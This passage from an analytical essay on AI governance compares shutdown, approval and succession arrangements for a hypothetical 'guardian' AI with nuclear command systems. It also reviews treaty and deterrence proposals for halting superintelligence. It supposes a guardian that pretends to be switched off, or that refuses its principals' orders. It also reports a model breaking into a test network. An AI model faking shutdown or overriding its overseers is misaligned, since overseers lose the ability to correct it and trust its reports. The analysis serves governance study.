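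Thompson thinks Perimeter made the world safer because Soviet leaders who saw a warning, like the one Petrov doubted, could wait to see whether it was real. Somebody would be able to retaliate even if they died waiting. But Blair writes that by the end of the Cold War, planners on both sides had so many doubts about every method of retaliation, including automated ones, that they preferred to strike first in a crisis. The two accounts are compatible if Perimeter eased the leaders' fear without removing it.

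A guardian could have a similar arrangement. Authority could pass to a junior duty officer beside the machines if the officials had switched on an emergency mode, separate sensors confirmed an attack, and no official answered. A rival would then gain less by killing the officials, and a person would still be in charge. But the duty officer would have little idea of what was going on and would be just as easy to threaten as the officials. A rival could also prevent the handover by imitating an official's voice when the guardian called.

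The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, partly so that the United States could not disable or trick it. Because of that secrecy, Perimeter could not deter an American attack in the way Schelling's commitments are supposed to. Officials who publish their arrangements for a guardian would have the opposite problem, because a rival would know which people to attack and in what order.

### A guardian nobody can switch off

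The rival would have no reason to attack the officials if they had no power over the guardian, but then nobody could stop the guardian if its values turned out to be wrong. The guardian would find it hard to tell an official whom a rival has deceived from one who has discovered a fault in the guardian, since both would confidently tell it to stop. Even a guardian with good values would sometimes guess wrongly, while one with bad values would have a strong reason to conclude that the official had been deceived, and might even believe it.

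With the officials removed, a rival could still fool the guardian, for instance with decoys, and nobody could overrule it.

The officials who give approval may also be the danger. A corrigible guardian strong enough to beat a rival AI could keep five officials in power for life, and they would hold the only off switch. A value-aligned guardian has an advantage here, because it would refuse to help them.

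Nuclear forces have no good answer to this problem. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, examines whether one person should be able to order the use of nuclear weapons, as the American president can. Defenders of the arrangement often say that officers would disobey an obviously insane order. Wellerstein thinks a bad decision in a real crisis, encouraged by aggressive advisers, is more likely than an obviously insane one, and that people might feel obliged to carry it out. He also notes that relying on officers as the check gives soldiers a veto over an elected leader. An AI that refused its principals' worst orders would hold a similar veto, and people would have to hope that it used the veto only on those orders.

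### Sharing the keys

Requiring several people to agree makes it harder to corrupt or abuse the guardian. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of bribing, fooling or frightening each of five officials. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the rival has a 41% chance of getting one. If three must agree, the chance drops below 1%. But requiring agreement also obstructs officials who have a good reason to order a shutdown. If each has an even chance of answering the phone in time, they can stop a malfunctioning guardian 97% of the time when one official is enough, but only 50% of the time when three are needed.

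These figures assume that each official would be compromised independently of the others. But one convincing forged video could deceive all five, and a threat to a city would frighten all of them at once. The keys would be safer with people who live in different countries, get their information from different sources and work for governments that distrust each other, though such people would also take longer to agree.

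Wellerstein also objects that an enemy could disable a system of shared authority by eliminating one of the people whose agreement it needs. He suggests that authority could pass to a single person in circumstances decided beforehand. This would allow a guardian that needs approval to keep working after an attack on the officials who give it. But a rival that had bribed one of five officials could then gain control over approval by killing the other four.

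Ordinary succession has similar problems. In the United States, presidential power passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, then the cabinet. Feaver and Geers think this would be too slow in a nuclear war, since the attack might kill many of these people and few of the rest would know the war plans. If communications failed and recovered repeatedly, several people might each believe they were president. A guardian that received contradictory orders from two officials who both claimed to have inherited authority would have to choose between them.

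Delay is a more promising remedy, and the Minuteman force has long used it. According to Blair, a single two-person crew can launch a squadron's fifty missiles, but only after a delay of at least thirty minutes, during which any other surviving crew can veto the launch. The squadron can therefore retaliate even if an enemy destroys four of its five crews, and it is hard for one rogue crew to start a war.

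One official's order to use the off switch could start a thirty-minute timer, after which the guardian would shut down unless two other officials objected. That defeats a bribe or a forged message, because the others have time to notice. It doesn't defeat a threat that frightens all the officials, and it gives a guardian with bad values half an hour to do more damage or to stop them from talking to each other.

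A duress signal, such as a second code that looks normal but means "someone is forcing me to do this", takes no extra time. Bank alarms have used the idea for years. It would help a kidnapped official, but not in the hostage case, where the officials really do want the guardian shut down. But a kidnapper will check whether the guardian has stopped, so the guardian would have to pretend to be off to protect her. Officials could then never be fully certain that a genuine shutdown had worked.

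The table sets out the costs of each remedy. The entries are inferences from the cases above.

| Remedy | Attack it answers | Slows the guardian? | Weakens correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve an action | Corrupting one official, or one official abusing the guardian | Yes | No |
| Several people must agree to a shutdown | Corrupting one official | No | Yes, because one official who sees a fault can't stop it |
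| Ringing back to check an order | Impersonation | Slightly, for approvals | Slightly, for orders to stop |
| Delayed shutdown with a veto | Forged orders and bribes | No | Yes, for as long as the delay lasts |
| Duress signal | Force against an official | No | Yes, if the guardian may fake a shutdown |
| Succession rules | Killing or isolating officials | Yes, until the successor is ready | Somewhat, because the wrong person may inherit |
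| No shutdown during a threat | Hostage-taking | No | Yes, severely |

Every remedy that stops a rival from switching the guardian off also makes it harder for the officials to do so. They can reduce this problem by letting any one official order a pause but requiring three for a full shutdown. During a pause, the guardian would maintain existing blocks but take no new action that people couldn't undo. A rival that frightened one official would then get only a pause, and a guardian with bad values would lose its most dangerous options as soon as one official objected. But a pause wouldn't help an official woken at 3.15 because the guardian has cut off a hospital. That block would already be in place, and she would need two colleagues to get it lifted.

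## Slowing the threats down to human speed

Pauses, shared keys and standing orders all take the rival's speed as given. In the 3 a.m. scene, though, the program could double every five minutes only because somebody had trained it, somebody had let a copy escape, and the data centres were full of chips that could run it. The training took months, and filling the data centres took longer. People who intervened then would have had time to argue, consult lawyers and change their minds.

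Premise 1 includes the claim that only an AI can carry out stabilising tasks. Yudkowsky argues that otherwise people could do them now. Researchers at MIRI, the institute he co-founded, have since written a detailed plan for people to carry out.

### An agreement to halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to do it safely. They believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but concede that governments had no wish to. If they are right, Yudkowsky's inference has a gap, because people may have failed to act out of disagreement about the danger, not because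 the work is beyond them. A guardian could get past that disagreement only by overriding the people who disagree.

The treaty would limit training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. It would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

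Inspectors could enforce these limits because large runs need thousands of specialised chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The authorities would use sales records, satellite pictures, interviews and whistleblowers to search for undeclared clusters. A very large cluster would be hard to hide because each H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home.

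The table shows how long Scher and colleagues estimate a cluster would take to reach the ceiling, and the date by which they expect the authorities to have registered clusters of that size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the ceiling | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
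| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For most cluster sizes, the authorities would arrive at about the time the owner could first have finished a banned run. The biggest sites could exceed the limit in an afternoon, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. The mid-sized clusters in the table are more worrying. Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and could probably find one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, ended up in one secret building, its owners would need 12 days to exceed the limit.

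The times in the table hold only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could complete a run equivalent to today's ceiling in 81 days, and after four years in nine days. A single invention can cut the requirement by more than a year's typical progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. The estimate may be out of date, because technology companies now use AI to write much of their code.

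For this reason the treaty would also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, though Scher and colleagues propose this reluctantly. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI, and that verifying the ban would be complex. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because research can't be seen by satellite as a data centre can.

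### Who would enforce it, and how fast

An executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously before taking any new step. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council ordered an inspection, the country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. People can work at this pace, and in the model of the harm from waiting, review is nearly always worthwhile when a threat is slow, because an attack is unlikely to finish before the review does. A committee could also examine 20 inspections a year properly, though police searching for small clusters within their own country would have many more to handle.

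One provision, like a standing order given to a person, would let the head of the coalition's technical staff tighten the limits at once if delay created a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The council must approve inspections unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The two founders would have to rely on their own spies to catch each other. To stop a violation, they would have the treaty's last resort, which Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions. Any member with credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It should try sanctions first unless the matter was urgent, and it would have to announce its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members would promise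 not to retaliate, and the council would judge the action afterwards. One government would therefore make the gravest decision, perhaps on evidence that the others had not seen, though its officials would usually have weeks to think about it.

The 24 hours before an inspection may be too long. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but the clause allowing this doesn't cover data leaving over a network. A ten-gigabit link can carry about 108 terabytes in a day, enough for a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model.

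The treaty also targets the creation of new models, and existing ones are harder to police. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs didn't obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by being run. They add that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe without further training, governments will have to control how people run it, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. Their assessment of existing AIs is now more than a year old, and in that time GPT-6 Astra has broken into AISI's well-protected test network in every completed run. The program in the 3 a.m. scene needs no further training either, though a halt would have been the right remedy for it a year earlier.

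Even a successful halt might not last. Scher and colleagues chose to let existing chips keep running because the chips are very useful. That shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the rules. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, Scher and colleagues think a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. A member could also leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. For countries that want more assurance, the draft agreement mentions switches inside each other's clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would act in seconds, but people would have agreed to them years earlier.

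### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to restrain each other without a treaty. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world with AI, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

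The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt its training data or degrade its model, so that an expensive training run produced a disappointing result. If that didn't work, the attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep this escalation from accidentally leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other clearly what each step involves, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection of their projects.

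Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would work, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and a treaty without verification would be ineffective. The MIRI draft partly answers this, since it consists largely of verification measures. Its Protective Actions escalate in much the same way as the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues, from sanctions through sabotage to air strikes. The plans differ mainly in whether governments agree on limits and inspections before anyone attacks.

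Under MAIM, as under the treaty, people can make the decisions because a large training run is slow and visible. Most of the criticisms are reasons to doubt that training will stay slow and visible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the first condition is harder to meet than the proposal allows, because a government that watches its rival's electricity use would miss a new method that made training seven times cheaper. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that nobody has drawn clear red lines that outsiders could monitor, and doubts that sabotage would stop the work. It adds that the enormous stakes and the uncertainty make each side's calculation volatile.

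A forum essay, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that the threats don't settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, and that more miscalculation will result. This is plausible on the early rungs of the ladder. A country knows when a nuclear bomb has hit it, but it may not know whether a training run gave poor results because of a foreign agent or an ordinary mistake in the code. Leaders who guessed wrong might retaliate for an attack that never happened, or dismiss a real one as bad luck and keep going.

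*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat against them, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. This seems the hardest problem to fix. Better computer security would help a guardian protect hospitals, but it would also protect a secret laboratory from the governments trying to stop it.

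Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance without trying to stop it, so threats of sabotage will come in any case, and the right measures could make them part of a more stable deterrent. This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't establish that the result would be stable, and a deterrent that lasts only until data centres become secure would gain a few years at most.

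### Many institutions or one decisive act

Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), accepts that humanity needs to change course sharply, but objects to having a single laboratory, person or AI do it in one act. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is made far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it.

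Critch gives two reasons for preferring the process. It is safer, because it changes the world piece by piece. It is also easier, because no one group alarms the others by planning to transform the world alone. If a laboratory were known to be planning to burn everyone else's chips, its competitors would be frightened into rushing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to break property laws and cross borders for the greater good, and its chief executive would have to consider whether one of them might steal a model and use it against him. Critch doesn't predict that the process will succeed, and he admits that it involves many coordination problems.

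Yudkowsky replied under the essay that the immune system sounds mild only because Critch left it vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be open that such actions are frightening, and said nobody can tell whether Critch's proposal is less frightening until it is more specific. Another commenter thought the devices would in practice be missiles with conventional warheads, and asked how often they would fire by mistake and what would happen if the suspected rogue AI was in Russia.

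The MIRI treaty is the kind of detailed answer Yudkowsky asked for. It specifies the inspectors, the limits and the violence, and some of it is frightening, as he said it would be. It is also a pivotal process in Critch's sense, since many governments would carry out parts of it under rules they had read. An official in each country could refuse to do her part, and a rival could not gain control of the whole by bribing or threatening five people. These are advantages over a single act, even if the coercion at the end is the same.

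The remaining argument for a decisive act is that time may be short. Yudkowsky objected that moderate measures wouldn't stop some other developer from destroying the world six months later. Processes shared among institutions are slow. The 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Whether the world has time for such a process depends on how long the most careful developers stay ahead of the rest.

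### A lead of four months or eighteen

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and the next developer would catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

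Suppose a closed model proves able to break into hospitals, waterworks and power companies without help, and officials want those organisations to repair their software before an open model can do the same. The numbers here are invented. Testers need a month to confirm the result, and engineers need another month to write and check the repairs. Each month, 1,000 of the 12,000 organisations can schedule the work, try the repair on a spare machine and install it, so the whole job takes 14 months.

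With a lead of 18 months, the officials finish with four months to spare. Each hospital's engineer can refuse a repair that breaks a scanner and ask for a better one, and the guardian only helps to write the software. With a lead of four months, only 2,000 of the 12,000 organisations are ready. To reach all of them in time, the officials would have to work six times as fast. They could let the guardian install repairs without asking each organisation, but some repairs would break things. They could also keep the approvals and leave 10,000 organisations exposed, or forbid open models with this ability and hope that every developer obeys.

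People still make the main decision in the short case, since four months is plenty of time to choose among those options. But they can no longer decide case by case. A longer lead therefore reduces how much of a guardian's work has to follow standing orders.

Neither a four-month lead nor an 18-month lead is long enough to negotiate a treaty from scratch. Gathering the chips would take 120 days, which would use up nearly all of the shorter lead and leave about 14 months of the longer one for diplomacy. Scher and colleagues therefore list steps governments could take before they agree on a halt, such as locating the chips, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and developing chips that inspectors can monitor remotely. They rely on an estimate that developing these chips will take two to five years.

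Governments could also try to lengthen the lead. If a follower's chip supply stayed fixed and it gained only from the threefold yearly improvement in efficiency, then with 1/k of the leader's computing power it would be log k / log 3 years behind. On this rough calculation, a 1.4-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of only about four months, while export controls that held followers to a fifth of the leader's computing power would give about 18 months. The real lead would be shorter, because followers also buy more chips and learn from the leader's published work, and it would disappear almost immediately if someone stole the leader's weights.

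Epoch AI's four months is a broad estimate, and the lag could be longer or shorter for the few abilities that matter most to a guardian. The lag also depends partly on what companies choose to publish, so a law against releasing the most dangerous models would lengthen it without restricting anyone's training. The law couldn't recall models that are already public, though, and Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above their ceiling by mid-2025, many of them open.

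### When a slower guardian can still win

Slowing a threat is unnecessary if the guardian can be slower than its rival and still stop it. Whether it can depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to stop the attack. Premise 5, that a guardian which waits for approval loses, assumes that the attacker has the advantage at the moment of the attack. If the defenders have already repaired every flaw in a machine, an intruder that can spread in 27 seconds gains nothing from its speed.

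The case for the defender looks strongest in computer security. Programs in the AI Cyber Challenge averaged $152 per task, and at that price a government could pay for half a million repairs with $76 million. A commenter on Critch's essay argues that engineers can already build machines that are effectively impossible to hack. Such machines run fixed code from memory that nobody can rewrite, accept very few inputs, and have several computers that check each other's results. Another commenter replied that a system for detecting rogue AI can't be built this way, because it has to take in huge amounts of data and receive constant updates. Both may be right, since engineers could build the controls of a water pump that way, but the guardian itself would remain open to attack.

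Hendrycks and colleagues argue that critical infrastructure is easier to attack than to defend, because operators often leave software flaws unfixed for years. Some systems can't stop for maintenance, and others run programs whose makers have gone out of business. Scher and colleagues accept that defence may eventually win, but expect a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has had time to strengthen.

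Biology probably favours the attacker, who has to release a disease only once, while defenders may need billions of doses of a vaccine. Defenders can also use masks and air filters, which work against diseases nobody has seen before, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began mass vaccination that December. An AI that responded in seconds would save very little of those eleven months, so waiting for human approval loses little time here, even though the attacker has the advantage.

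Hidden training projects favour the defender, who needs to find only one building, while the cheat has to keep its chips, electricity and staff secret for months. The defender's advantage shrinks as training becomes cheaper.

Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will produce at least one technology that is both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. The arithmetic supports them if there are many new technologies. If each of 20 had an independent 10% chance of being both, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was. But such a technology needn't be fast or cheap. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to produce. If the next weapon also needs hard-to-make materials or a large factory, officials could control those at their own pace.

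Premise 5 is therefore strongest for threats that are fast and take fewer resources to launch than to stop. Attacks on unpatched computer networks are the clearest example. A well-run company could take weeks to patch its network, and a hospital whose scanners depend on software from a bankrupt manufacturer could remain vulnerable until it replaces the scanners.
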